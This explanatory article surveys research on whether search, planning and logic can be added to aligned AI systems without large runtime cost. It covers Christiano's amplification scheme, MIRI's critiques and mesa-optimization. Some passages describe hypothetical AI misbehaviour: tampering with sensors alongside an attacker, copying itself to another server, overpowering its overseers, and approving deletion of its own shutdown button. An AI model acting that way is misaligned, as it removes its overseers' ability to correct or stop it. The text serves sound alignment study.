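# Whether search, planning and logic in AI systems can preserve alignment without losing runtime performance

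## What search, planning and logic do in an AI system, and what is asked of them

Many AI systems combine learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, with non-learned components, whose algorithms people wrote by hand. A neural network that reads a customer's email is a learned component, while route planners, constraint solvers and proof engines are non-learned. Most non-learned components do search, planning or deduction. Search generates many candidates and keeps those that score best. Planning is search over sequences of actions, and it needs a model of what each action does. Deduction derives conclusions from stated premises by fixed rules.

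AI alignment research is about how to build systems that try to do what their users want, and much of it concerns learned components. A narrower question, open since at least 2017, is whether search, planning and deduction can be added to an aligned system without making it pursue something the user does not want, or making it much slower or weaker than a system whose builders ignored alignment.

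### A travel agent built from three parts

Suppose a customer tells an automated travel agent that she has a meeting in Lisbon at 14:00 on Tuesday, wants to spend less than €500, and doesn't want a gruelling journey. A language model, the learned component, could turn her request into a goal (reach Lisbon by 13:00 on Tuesday), a hard limit (€500) and a formula for scoring itineraries. A planner would then search combinations of flights, trains and hotels for one that scores well, and a constraint solver would check that the pieces fit together, given the connection times, fare rules and budget. The planner and the solver would work only on the language model's translation of the customer's words.

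### Choosing the highest-scoring plan

The simplest planner lists every itinerary it can build, scores each one and returns the best. In symbols, it returns

a* = argmax U(a), over all a in A,

where A is the set of candidate plans and U is the evaluator, the thing that scores them. Say the language model wrote this evaluator:

U = −(price in euros) − 10 × (hours of travel) − 30 × (number of changes).

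A direct flight on Tuesday morning costs €420 and takes three hours, so it scores −450. A flight with one change costs €310 and takes six hours, so it scores −400. A pair of separate tickets costs €90 in total, with one change and fifteen hours of travel, most of them overnight on the floor of a terminal. It scores −270, by far the highest of the three.

The planner made no error, but the formula has no term for a night without a bed or for the risk that a late first flight voids the second ticket. A planner that considered only the two ordinary itineraries would have booked the one with a single change, and the customer would never have learned that the formula was bad.

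The maximization step contains nothing about the customer. Her intent enters the procedure through U, the choice of what goes into A, and the data used to predict what each booking leads to, and it can be lost at any of these points. If the timetable feed lists a forty-minute connection but omits that passengers must collect their bags and check in again, even a good U will rank the wrong trip first.

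### Tree search with a learned policy and value function

There are soon too many itineraries to list. Thirty options at each of six steps give 30⁶, or 729 million. Monte Carlo tree search, the method that DeepMind combined with neural networks in its Go program AlphaGo, examines a small part of such a tree and concentrates on the promising branches. Two learned components guide it. The policy gives each possible next step a prior probability P of being worth exploring. The value function estimates from a partial itinerary how good the finished trip will be, here on a scale from 0 to 1. One pass of the search runs as follows.

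1. Start from the empty itinerary and walk down the tree. At each point s, take the step a with the largest value of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). Q is the average value found so far below that step, N(s,a) counts earlier visits to it, N(s) is the total for all steps from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.
2. On reaching an itinerary that is not yet in the tree, add it, and let the policy assign probabilities to its possible continuations.
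3. Let the value function estimate how good the result will be.
4. Carry the estimate back up the path, updating Q and N at every step along it.

Suppose the search has tried a flight as the first step 50 times, with an average value of 0.60, and a night train 4 times, with an average of 0.50. The policy gave the flight a probability of 0.7 and the train 0.2. With c = 1, the flight scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and the train scores 0.50 + 0.29 = 0.79, so the next pass explores the train despite its lower average. After thousands of passes, the program chooses the first step it has tried most often.

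People wrote this search loop, but almost all its information about the customer comes from the two networks. If the company trained the value function on completed purchases, it predicts what people buy, which differs from what they are glad to have bought. The search keeps returning to branches with high estimates and cannot distinguish a good trip from one that the network overrates. The policy can also lose the customer's intent, and this is harder to notice. A step with a prior near zero gets almost no visits, so the search may never consider the ideal itinerary.

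### What a SAT solver does

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause requires at least one of several statements about those variables to hold. The solver either finds an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause or reports that none exists.

Let e stand for "take the Monday evening flight" (€390), m for "take the Tuesday morning flight" and h for "book a hotel for Monday night" (€130). The travel agent's rules become four clauses:

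- e or m (she has to fly);
- not e, or not m (she flies once);
- not e, or h (an evening arrival needs a bed);
- not e, or not h (flight and hotel together cost €520, which breaks the budget).

The solver begins with a guess, say that e is true. The second clause then forces m to be false and the third forces h to be true, which violates the fourth. The solver traces the conflict back to e alone and adds the clause "not e", so that it never tries setting e to true again. With e false, the first clause forces m to be true, and every clause holds. If a fifth clause had ruled out the morning flight, the solver would have reported that no itinerary exists. Modern solvers repeat this cycle of guessing, propagating and recording conflicts very quickly. But n variables allow 2ⁿ assignments, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

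A SAT solver receives the customer's intent only through the clauses. If the language model had written "arrive by 14:00" instead of 13:00, the solver would return a solution that satisfies every clause but has the customer landing as her meeting starts. A less obvious problem is that the solver stops at the first assignment that works, so anything the customer cares about that the clauses omit depends on the order in which the program guessed. In the example, no clause determines whether h is true once e is false, so she could pay for a hotel room in Lisbon on a night she spends at home.

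### Where the question comes from

The question took its present form in a discussion of the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) describes his general approach as looking at a system that would do something bad and then creating an equally powerful one that does something good. ALBA was his scheme for building the good system. It makes many calls to a weaker aligned system to produce the judgement of a stronger one (amplification), trains a fast model to imitate the result (distillation), and repeats.

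Taylor objected that ALBA could match only rivals that work through learning, since it would copy the part of a rival's competence that feedback can explain. This includes object recognition, because there is feedback on it. It excludes philosophy because, although people can give feedback on philosophical answers, they need a strategy for judging those answers that the feedback does not explain. She argued that a rival whose strength came from forms of thinking that are hard to learn, such as search and logic, would have an advantage ALBA could not reproduce. She also described systems that people might have reason to think powerful on grounds other than learning, such as one organised like a human brain or one that reasons according to an explicit human theory of reasoning.

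Christiano replied that he mostly agreed with her account of his position. He granted that AI has drivers other than learning, but gave three reasons for beginning with learning: it was the dominant component of powerful AI, it posed a much harder safety problem than the other techniques under discussion, and he got stuck on it whenever he tried to analyse the alternatives. He has also held that ALBA could incorporate search in a straightforward way. His reasons for beginning with learning do not settle what happens when someone attaches a strong planner to an aligned model.

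In the comments under Taylor's post, Christiano asked whether a careful reasoner may use a toaster, a relativity textbook or a SAT solver that an ordinary engineer designed, given that nobody has a philosophical theory of how the engineer thinks. Another participant answered that the solver is safe for certain purposes, because its user can verify the answer. Anyone can verify the proposed Lisbon itinerary this way by substituting it into the four clauses, but substitution cannot show whether the clauses match what the customer meant.

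Two years later, Christiano (2019) included the division between kinds of algorithm in a map of the whole field, a slide from a talk he posted as *AI alignment landscape*. Near the top, the map separates making AI aligned from making it competent and from coping with its effects on the world. Further down, it divides the algorithms to be aligned into planning, deduction and learning, and it highlights the areas where Christiano spends most of his time. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that Christiano was mostly thinking about learning, and not about planning and deduction. Shah added that he would not be surprised if the upper levels of the map fitted powerful deductive systems less well.

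In the talk, Christiano sketched two ways planning might go wrong. The standard for judging actions might differ from what people want, as with the night in the terminal, or the planner might use a faulty decision theory, the rule for choosing an action based on beliefs about its consequences. He said little about deduction beyond suggesting that its failures could be subtler. One possible failure is that valid rules applied to badly chosen premises yield conclusions that follow logically but that nobody should act on. This does little harm if a program only prints theorems, but it could do a good deal if the program uses them to book flights or run a power grid.

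### What counts as success, and what it may cost

Alignment here means that a system is trying to do what its user wants. An aligned system can still make mistakes. A travel agent who misreads a timetable is incompetent but not misaligned, unlike one who steers customers towards hotels that pay the agent commission. It would be odd to say that a SAT solver is trying to do anything, so the definition has to apply to the whole system. Adding a component preserves alignment if the whole system does not end up pursuing something the user does not want.

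The alignment tax is whatever is lost by insisting on an aligned system instead of the best unaligned one. The reference entry *Alignment tax* includes lost performance as well as money. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where aligning the system makes it useless.

A system with little or no alignment tax is competitive. Christiano's *Desiderata for AI alignment* requires an aligned system to be as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means, without much extra data or computation, extra engineering for each domain, or restrictions on technique. The last condition matters most for search and logic. A proposal that keeps a system safe by forbidding tree search fails it, and Christiano objects that nobody can say in advance how badly such proposals fail. This matters to him because developers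 compete. If keeping control of a system makes it less efficient, the developers who accept the most risk will by default build the most efficient systems, and only regulation or international agreement could prevent that.

"Cost" can refer to three things that are easy to confuse. Runtime overhead is the extra time or computation per decision, as a multiple of what the unmodified component needs. If the planner takes two seconds and a safety check adds one, the overhead is 0.5. Lost quality means a worse result. For example, a planner limited to an approved list of itineraries might answer just as fast but book a trip that costs €60 more. Design and training work is what people and machines do before the system is put into use, such as writing constraints, rating sample itineraries and training the value function.

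Developers can sometimes move slow computation from operation to training. *AI control on the cheap*, by Christiano, considers an overseer who spends several hours, with hundreds of queries to AI assistants, judging a decision that the system made in a minute. The overseer's judgements serve only as training data, so they add no computation during operation. To reduce the work needed in training, Christiano proposed giving the system an easily computed reward R on every trial and consulting the overseer on a small random fraction ε of trials. On those trials the system receives an additional (A − R)/ε, where A is the overseer's score. The average reward is then R + ε · (A − R)/ε = A, the same as if the overseer had scored every trial. However, the correction adds noise with a variance of (A − R)²(1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.01, this is 99 times the squared gap between the two scores, so the method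 is practical only where R is already a good proxy for A.

This exchange suits learned components. The travel agent's value function could be trained on a great deal of resource-intensive judgement and still run as fast as before. A hand-written solver has no training phase, so if safety requires a check on each of its answers, the check adds computation every time the solver runs.

Christiano sets a fairly exact standard for runtime overhead in his post *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, which poses the alignment problem for an imaginary perfect optimizer. He asks that the proportional overhead ideally converge to zero as the models grow more complex, and that at worst it be a constant factor. A check that always takes one second meets the ideal, because it adds 50 per cent to a two-second search but only half a per cent to a 200-second search. A check that always takes as long as the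 search itself doubles the total time at every scale, which is the constant-factor case. If checking time grows faster than search time, the proportional overhead has no limit and the standard is not met. In the discussion under the post, Christiano said it might be productive to relax the requirement to allow any polynomial slowdown, but he thought dropping it altogether was probably a mistake.

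The standard concerns growth and sets no limit on the constant. A factor of a thousand would satisfy it, but would turn the two-second search into a wait of more than half an hour. In *AI control on the cheap*, Christiano guessed that society could probably cope if aligned AI were 10 per cent more expensive, or perhaps even twice as expensive. He still preferred to aim for no overhead at all, because he suspected that many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies would turn out to be completely impractical.

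## The view that every component can have an aligned version at small cost

Christiano aimed for no overhead because he wanted aligned systems to keep pace with whatever other people build. His slides from January 2017 pair a benchmark AI, which is an unaligned system that works, with an aligned analog that should keep up with it as the underlying techniques improve (Christiano, 2017). He noted that each possible AI poses a different problem, so an aligned image classifier might be of little help in aligning a route planner. Where researchers find no analog, he wrote, the problem becomes legal and political, and its difficulty depends on how close they got. An industry would presumably accept planners that are 10 per cent slower more readily than planners that are ten times slower.

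Taylor has described the method behind this view. When an unaligned system is competent for some reason, researchers should either build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason or find a fundamental obstruction to building one. A planner is competent because it considers a great many candidates. An aligned version would have to consider about as many and choose among them by a standard the customer would accept.

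### Safe ingredients that combine safely

In the comments under Taylor's 2017 post, the alignment writer Wei Dai asked Christiano why learning has to be aligned at all. Dai suggested that a learned component might only need to be well understood and well behaved, so that engineers could use it inside a larger aligned design containing search and logic. Christiano answered that in either case the component should be benign (roughly, not working against its users) or corrigible (roughly, letting them correct it). He hoped for "safe and safely composable versions of each important AI ingredient".

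Christiano therefore saw learning as only a starting point. He had written elsewhere that researchers "can and should try to do the same for other AI components". He understood the agent foundations agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies idealised models of reasoning, as mostly addressing those other components. Dai found this hard to reconcile with the way people commonly described the two programmes as rivals. He concluded that Christiano expected the other components to be fairly easy to integrate once learning was aligned, which would make MIRI's work more valuable as a fallback than as a complement.

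Christiano told Dai that ALBA could incorporate search and planning "in a straightforward way". He was vaguer about logic, writing that it was hard to say what a useful logical technique would look like other than running an agent for a while, which ALBA can also do. That description fits a mathematician's reasoning better than it fits a SAT solver, which may take millions of steps that no aligned agent ever considers individually.

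He had sounded less confident earlier that year. In March 2017 he wrote that his scheme did not apply to components that are not trained end to end, and he named reinforcement learning with extensive planning as a likely obstacle.

### From a slow judge to a fast one

ALBA begins with a person, H, whom its designers trust. H's scores are the reward used to train an agent, A, which is less capable than H but far faster. In the amplification step, H gets an hour to think and may consult A thousands of times. This combination, written Hᴬ, takes thousands of times as many resources to run as A but should make better decisions. The next round starts by distilling Hᴬ's judgements into a new fast agent.

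In the travel example, H might be an experienced travel agent who rates itineraries. She could have one copy of A read the baggage rules, another look up how often the first flight runs late, and a third go through the customer's old complaints. A value function trained on her ratings could learn to give the itinerary with the night in the terminal a lower score without anyone repeating that research.

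The trained agent can do a task only if Hᴬ can do it and the training method can learn it. An aligned system may therefore perform worse than an unaligned one because its overseer cannot judge some kind of work, or because the distilled network cannot learn the overseer's judgement. Christiano argued that repeated rounds of amplification and distillation could still reach the state of the art if amplification can raise an agent past every level of capability below the maximum. He acknowledged that he had not formalized this claim or the claim that the agents stay benign.

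He also warned that the probability of error might grow exponentially over the rounds. Suppose a deliberation makes 100 calls and goes wrong if any of them does, and that distillation passes the errors on to the next round. An error rate of one in a million becomes one in 10,000 after one round, about one in 100 after two, and 63 per cent after three. Deliberations that cross-check their own steps could have much lower error rates, but someone has to design them.

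Christiano found a working example of the cycle in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. It chose each move with 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by its networks, and trained its policy to predict the move that the search would choose. A better policy made the next search stronger, which gave the policy a better target. In an October 2017 essay, Christiano proposed the same cycle with deliberation in place of tree search. He wrote that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a nearly aligned policy think for longer might.

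### Search inside the amplification step

The obvious way to add search to ALBA is to make it part of the amplification step. The overseer has the model propose candidates, judges them with the help of assistants, and keeps the best. Distillation then trains the model to produce that choice directly. No single step can cover an exponentially large tree, so the search has to deepen over several rounds.

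In a later discussion with Christiano, commenters applied this to a search for binary strings that meet some condition. Trying every 20-bit string takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. If earlier rounds have taught the model to complete the last ten bits in one call, the search only has to cover the first ten, which takes 1,024 calls.

The saving disappears if what the model learned on short strings does not carry over to longer ones. One commenter imagined a model that became fast by learning that the first bit of the answer nearly always equals the parity of the problem statement (whether it contains an even or odd number of ones). The model cannot inspect the shortcuts it has learned. When the string is one bit longer, it splits the problem into strings that start with 0 and strings that start with 1, and the shortcut does not speed up either half.

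Another commenter suggested also training the model to estimate how likely a partial string is to lead to a solution, then searching the likelier half first. A value function does the same job in ordinary tree search. This reduces the average search time but not the worst case. The commenter conceded that some shortcuts would still not transfer, and that within a certain range of ability an unaligned agent might solve problems that an aligned one could not. Christiano judged amplification against reinforcement learning, so he did not mind if it could not solve a task that a reinforcement learner could not solve either.

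Christiano wrote that anyone who ignores alignment can put an exponential search into the amplification step. The difficulty is doing so without introducing malign optimization. When he told Dai that the extension was straightforward, he named security amplification as the main obstacle. This is the problem of turning a judge into one that fewer inputs can fool. Search makes the problem pressing because a program that tries enough hotel descriptions will eventually find a false one that the judge believes.

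He was optimistic because ALBA needs security amplification with or without search. That seems right, but search may still add to the difficulty. A judge who is safe when evaluating the few dozen itineraries an ordinary travel agent would suggest may be quite unsafe when evaluating the strangest of ten million.

### A benchmark built around tree search

Dai asked for a post that spelled out the straightforward extension. A benchmark that Christiano published in March 2018 partly provides one, since the system he wanted to make safe is built around tree search. It trains three learned components in parallel.

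- A policy and a value function learn roughly as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's version of AlphaGo Zero for several board games. Monte Carlo tree search improves on the policy's choices, the policy learns to predict the best action found, and the value function learns to predict the search's estimate.
- A generative model learns to predict the sequence of actions and observations, and so serves as the model of the world that planning requires.
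- A reward function learns from people, who watch sequences of actions with their predicted observations and give them scores. The system shows them the sequences it considers most promising.

The system also uses tree search to choose actions in operation. Christiano thought that such a system with very large networks could plausibly outcompete people decisively, and that it was unsafe.

One problem is what the search optimizes for. Once plans become too complicated to follow, people can only score what they expect to observe, and there are usually more ways to make observations look good than to make the world good. A travel company that trains its system on customer ratings would reward it for sending the survey at the boarding gate, before the customer finds out that she has to spend the night in a terminal. In Christiano's more serious examples, a system could work with an outside attacker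 who corrupts its sensors, or run a copy of itself on another server to arrange the corruption from there. Search looks for whatever sequence of actions earns the highest reward, so it puts its computing power directly into finding such plans.

He saw two ways to define a better reward and thought both unworkable. People could reward the system for keeping them in control, but they can only observe whether they seem to be in control. They could reward it for producing a good world, but they would then have to judge the whole world far into the future.

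Even with a perfect reward, many different networks would fit the training data equally well, and some of them would encode the wrong goals. In an unfamiliar situation, a policy and value function with such goals would direct a powerful search at the wrong objective. The reward model may also assign a very high score to a terrible outcome that nobody thought to include in training.

Selection makes small errors matter. Suppose the reward model scores 9,999 of 10,000 plans correctly but rates the remaining one, a disaster, above all the others. A search that scores every plan and picks the highest-rated one will choose the disaster every time, whereas a program that picked at random would choose it about once in 10,000 decisions.

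People can correct such errors by scoring the sequences involved and adding them to the training data. Christiano expected serious trouble only where errors resist correction. He feared that each round of feedback might then only make it harder for the system to tamper with its own observations, until the only way left to do so was to overpower the people around it.

His fix keeps the system about as powerful but changes how people judge and test it. Amplification has to produce overseers good enough to evaluate what the search proposes, without significant overhead. Reliability techniques have to remove bad behaviour from the trained networks, including on inputs that were not in their training data. Candidates include training on deliberately difficult cases, formal verification, and tools that show how a network works. Both tasks need a usable definition of bad behaviour, and his leading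 candidate was incorrigibility, or resistance to correction. He presented all this as a set of research problems and claimed only that his work had a chance of producing a system that was nearly as good as the benchmark and would do nothing terrible.

### The cost of a careful judge

A planner might make 10,000 evaluations per decision, each a single call to a value network. If the company replaced each call with a deliberation of 100 calls to make the planner safer, a decision would take 1,000,000 calls, and a two-second search would take more than three minutes. If each assistant in a deliberation also ran its own 100-call deliberation, a decision would take 100 million calls.

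Distillation moves most of this extra computation into training. Suppose the company uses the deliberation to judge a million sample itineraries once, which takes 100 million calls, and trains a value network of the original size to reproduce the judgments. Each decision then takes 10,000 calls again, with no runtime overhead. The judging adds 1 per cent to the 10 billion calls needed for a million decisions, but it takes ten times as many calls as the 10 million needed for a thousand decisions.

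A further round takes about as much compute as the one before, because its deliberations call the new fast network. The compute rises steeply if the overseer's assistants have to search as well. A deliberation of 100 searches takes a million evaluations, so a million such judgements take a trillion, a hundred times as many as the million decisions they were meant to improve. The company would therefore have to judge far fewer samples.

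Christiano's own accounting from March 2017 has the same structure. The overhead is the slowdown that reward learning and robustness cause in training, plus the number of calls to the overseer per call to the agent, multiplied by the overseer's relative cost. He said he would be happy with

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%.

Training a series of agents would add more. If each agent takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, the earlier ones together add 25 per cent to the final agent's training time (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …). Christiano offered these figures as hopes, not measurements.

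The calculation also assumes that a small network can reproduce the conclusions of a long deliberation. Where it can't, the planner could use the fast network for most of the search and deliberate only on the top-ranked itineraries. At 100 calls per itinerary, deliberating on the best ten adds 1,000 calls, or 10 per cent, and deliberating on the best hundred doubles the total. This helps only if the fast network ranks a good itinerary high enough to be included.

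### Doubts about keeping pace

Dai pointed out that Taylor had evidently missed the straightforward extension too. But Taylor's objection that ALBA can match only learning was about more than the missing extension. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano’s research agenda*, she compared the learner to an investor, who recognizes signs that a project will succeed, and the reasoner to an entrepreneur, who has to think through how to run it. ALBA produces agents like the investor, but its amplification step depends on a person who deliberates, and she knew of no model of limited reasoners that could be used to show that the step works.

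Christiano replied that he could probably do without such a model. An analysis could treat a reasoner simply as something that exerts a certain amount of optimization, and rely on plausible, well-supported empirical assumptions. He told another participant that he needs to show that deliberation can make a system smarter without introducing bad optimization. Experiments can measure whether deliberation makes the system smarter. Whether it introduces bad optimization is harder to formalize, and this is the question that matters for a component like tree search.

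Dai mainly doubted that AI systems could be aligned to complex human values without extra resources. He reasoned that a system with a human overseer or an elaborate account of human values at its core is more complicated than one with a simple goal, so it takes more resources to design, maintain and secure. He did not expect a theorem to prove this. He thought efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among possible designs, but that they will take longer to build for many messy reasons. Taylor was more sympathetic to the programme, but suspected that if it failed, it would be because finding one good AI design is much easier than converting every unaligned design into a competitive aligned one.

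Other critics objected to distillation. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that training yields a component that minimizes the loss its designers chose on typical inputs but behaves oddly on others, and that powerful optimization produces atypical inputs. A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay argued that developers who may use only training methods they trust to be safe will probably lose to developers who may use any method. He estimated the odds for a narrow version of the scheme, in which distillation is only supervised learning made safe. He guessed that this approach had a 5 per cent chance of reaching general AI within twice the time an unrestricted project would need, a 30 per cent chance within ten times and a 60 per cent chance within a hundred times. These guesses are about development time and don't bear directly on how fast the finished system would run.

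Christiano had put the chance as high as 50 per cent that his basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents by model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no planning. He later wrote that the techniques for making distillation reliable all felt very difficult, but that he had found no convincing deal-breaker. In a later exchange, he answered doubts that overseers could keep up with a planner by saying that the AI systems supervising it would receive the same data. The planner would then have no advantage in data, but judging a plan might still take more insight than finding it.

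Christiano also said he needed an aligned version only of the optimization that the training algorithm performs. Dai's argument seemed to require an aligned version of everything a capable reinforcement learner may eventually learn to do, including building other AI systems. As a test, Christiano suggested asking whether the same problem would arise with a secure human in the system's place. If so, it lies outside the alignment problem as he defines it. By this test, the tree search in his benchmark is part of the task, while a SAT solver that an aligned agent decides to use is one of the agent's tools, and using it badly would count as incompetence. The test is harder to apply when engineers add the solver themselves, as the travel company did.

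### From amplification to estimating rare failures

Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and had moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by December 2021, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP. A recent overview of ARC's work, whose author speaks only for himself, does not mention ALBA. The overview focuses on the reliability problem that ALBA left open, which is how to know that a trained network will not fail badly on an untried input.

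Ordinary testing is weak here, especially for a component inside a search. Suppose the distilled value network grossly overrates one itinerary in a billion. A test on a million random itineraries would almost certainly find nothing wrong. But if the search makes a million decisions and evaluates 10,000 itineraries for each, it will evaluate 10 billion in total. About ten of them will be grossly overrated, and the search will tend to choose those.

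ARC wants to estimate the probability of such failures from the network's weights, without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The overview illustrates the idea with the numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 even cases and 470 odd ones, sampling extends their average to the rest and gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06. The estimator that ARC would call mechanistic starts from the presumption that even and odd cases balance. Each checked number changes only its own contribution, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, which is practically zero. If the presumption is wrong, the researchers expect to find some structural reason, which they could supply to the estimator as advice.

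For multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, the centre has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. That result holds on average over randomly chosen weights, but the weights of trained networks are not random. The centre therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, feed it to the estimator, and train the model until the estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Since all this would happen before deployment, the finished model should run at its normal speed. The overview expresses hope for a "manageable alignment tax" but gives no figure.

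A planner would need an estimate that covers its search loop as well as its networks. The overview touches on search in its discussion of AlphaZero. A random seed and a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm completely determine AlphaZero's network. The author suggests that this program, together with a series of longer programs that run faster, might be the advice an estimator needs. But he reports that the centre does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind, and that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what the system should be aligned to.

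## The view that powerful search must be understood or avoided

Christiano hoped to keep the tree search in his benchmark and improve the judges and tests around it. Other researchers think a strong enough search will get past any judge people can build, so they believe builders must either understand why a system reasons as it does or avoid that kind of search.

Much of this view comes from MIRI. By early 2017 Taylor had written two accounts of it, based mainly on the opinions of three MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director. MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to both.

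### Why the highest-scoring plan tends to be strange

Taylor's accounts begin with two beliefs that Christiano shares. The first is that maximizing most objectives that seem useful at first gives weird results that are bad for people, and the second is that patching one failure usually leads to another. Yudkowsky (2016) describes both problems in *Edge instantiation*, drawing on a remark by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. The customer's night on the terminal floor was a mild example of this effect.

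The researcher Bill Hibbard suggested training an AI on pictures of smiling faces so that it would make people smile. Yudkowsky replied, in his best-known example, that a powerful optimizer would fill the universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The faces would be tiny because making each one as small as possible allows the largest number of them, not because the optimizer had randomly misread "smile".

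Patches to a machine's goal or constraints tend to leave other ways for the same problem to occur. Suppose a machine told to fill a cauldron gets a higher score for more water, so it floods the building. If the owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to carry the rest. If the owner changes the score to 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the machine can still raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by having helpers repeatedly refill the cauldron. A machine that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 no longer prefers the flood, but it doesn't rule it out either. *Edge instantiation* points out that one maximizing subroutine, such as a plan generator that minimizes its own disk space, could then lead the machine to choose the flood.

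Soares analysed a subtler patch in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk. A robot earns the score U₁ for filling the cauldron and, once someone presses its suspend button, the score U₂ for stopping. If one score is easier to earn, the robot gains by influencing whether anyone presses the button. Its designers can compensate by adding a constant θ to the second score:

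θ = max E[U₁] − max E[U₂],

where each maximum is over the robot's possible actions. The best expected score is now the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so the robot has no reason to interfere with it. But the robot has no reason to keep the button working either. It behaves as if the probability of a press were zero, and will happily approve an update that deletes the button's code.

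Soares thought powerful search could be used safely on some problems. He imagined a box that accepts any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. He would know how to use it to mine bitcoin or prove theorems, but not how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe. We have a complete formal definition of a valid proof, but nobody has one for an acceptable effect on the world. By this standard, a SAT solver is safe on a purely mathematical problem, but a planner that acts in the world is not.

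### Reasoning that people can explain

MIRI's response was to look for a theory of good reasoning. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* calls for theoretical knowledge of how to design agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers did not foresee. In Taylor's account, people can often clear up confusion about a mental process by working out which algorithm would produce it. If they managed this for intelligence as a whole, they could build a system that approximates the algorithm, and explain each of its actions by the reason an idealized person would have for it.

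Her example is minimax, a planning algorithm for two-player games. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 9 or 2, depending on the reply, and move B to a position worth 5 or 4. A counts as 2 and B as 4, so the program plays B. A careful human player would do the same, and could explain that A is better only if the opponent makes a mistake. A trained network might also play B, but its builders can't easily find the reason in its weights, so they have little basis for predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar position.

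On this view, hand-written tree search is among the less worrying parts of a system. Taylor distinguishes top-level reasoning, which designers understand as an algorithm, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces and designers don't understand. In AlphaGo, the tree search and training method are top-level reasoning, and whatever the policy network does is subsystem reasoning. MIRI feared that the first AI systems able to change the course of history would plan well, but would do so in their subsystems and towards goals nobody had chosen.

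Taylor noted that AlphaGo's top-level algorithms explained most of its performance, and that one could hope the same would be true of later systems. MIRI's researchers strongly doubted that it would be, though she said she found their reasons somewhat confusing. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with her prompted the write-up, doubted an earlier step in the argument, because he thought an AI might have very large effects while reasoning about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does in Go. Soares did not claim that builders need a theory of reasoning to make a capable system, and said he would be less worried if they needed one.

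Taylor acknowledged that a system with a transparent planner can still have the wrong goal. For example, a minimax program with bad position values loses even though people can see why it chose its moves.

Good reasoning may also have no compact theory. Taylor reports that Christiano suspects its details are as messy as biology. AI researchers have often tried to formalize how people think, but the success of deep learning suggests that systems usually do better by learning the rules. MIRI's plan also set a higher bar than Christiano's. As Dai observed, Christiano wanted aligned systems to match unaligned ones, whereas MIRI wanted to beat them before they could rapidly improve themselves.

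Taylor suggested that the two programmes might be combined. Theorists could look for a principled algorithm without worrying about its speed, and something like ALBA could distil it into a fast system. She called this idea vague. The combination would keep runtime overhead low, but the distilled network would presumably be opaque again, so its builders would still need Christiano's methods for making distillation reliable.

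### Opaque components with restricted capabilities

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a middle option. Developers build a powerful AI from algorithms that people understand, perhaps running them on a very large computing cluster. They monitor the problems it works on and do not let it modify itself extensively. Taylor adds that such a system can include opaque components if developers significantly restrict their capabilities. In the travel agent, a network could read emails and judge from photographs how comfortable a hotel looks, but could not make plans or write code.

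Good intentions are not enough to keep a system within such limits. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic better, so they invented calculators. A system that can't change its own code might similarly build an outside tool that thinks the way the system would prefer to.

The restrictions also give up any gains the system could have made by improving itself, and Arbital concedes that nobody knows whether a restricted AI could reach a decisive level of capability first. A commenter objected that the option meant building inefficient AI and then coordinating to keep efficient AI out of use, which he thought hopeless unless the world came to see the situation as dire. The reply was that the option matters if an organization with large resources, and perhaps a technical lead, can forgo the opaque improvements and bear the resulting alignment tax without falling behind a smaller rival.

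### How a search over programs can produce an optimizer

Training searches over the possible settings of a network's weights, and the network it finds may also search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analyse this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. When training produces a network that is an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

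Their argument runs as follows.

1. Training adjusts a network until it scores well on the training examples.
2. If a task involves too many different situations for stored rules to cover, a network that works out a good action in each one will score better.
3. As in Christiano's benchmark, many internal objectives fit the training examples equally well, so the network may skilfully pursue the wrong one in a new situation.

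Hubinger and colleagues support the second step with a small model. Let P be the amount of optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let N be the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network itself performs x bits of optimization whenever it runs, and training has to spend f(x) bits to give it that ability. Each situation then receives a total of

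(P − f(x))/N + x.

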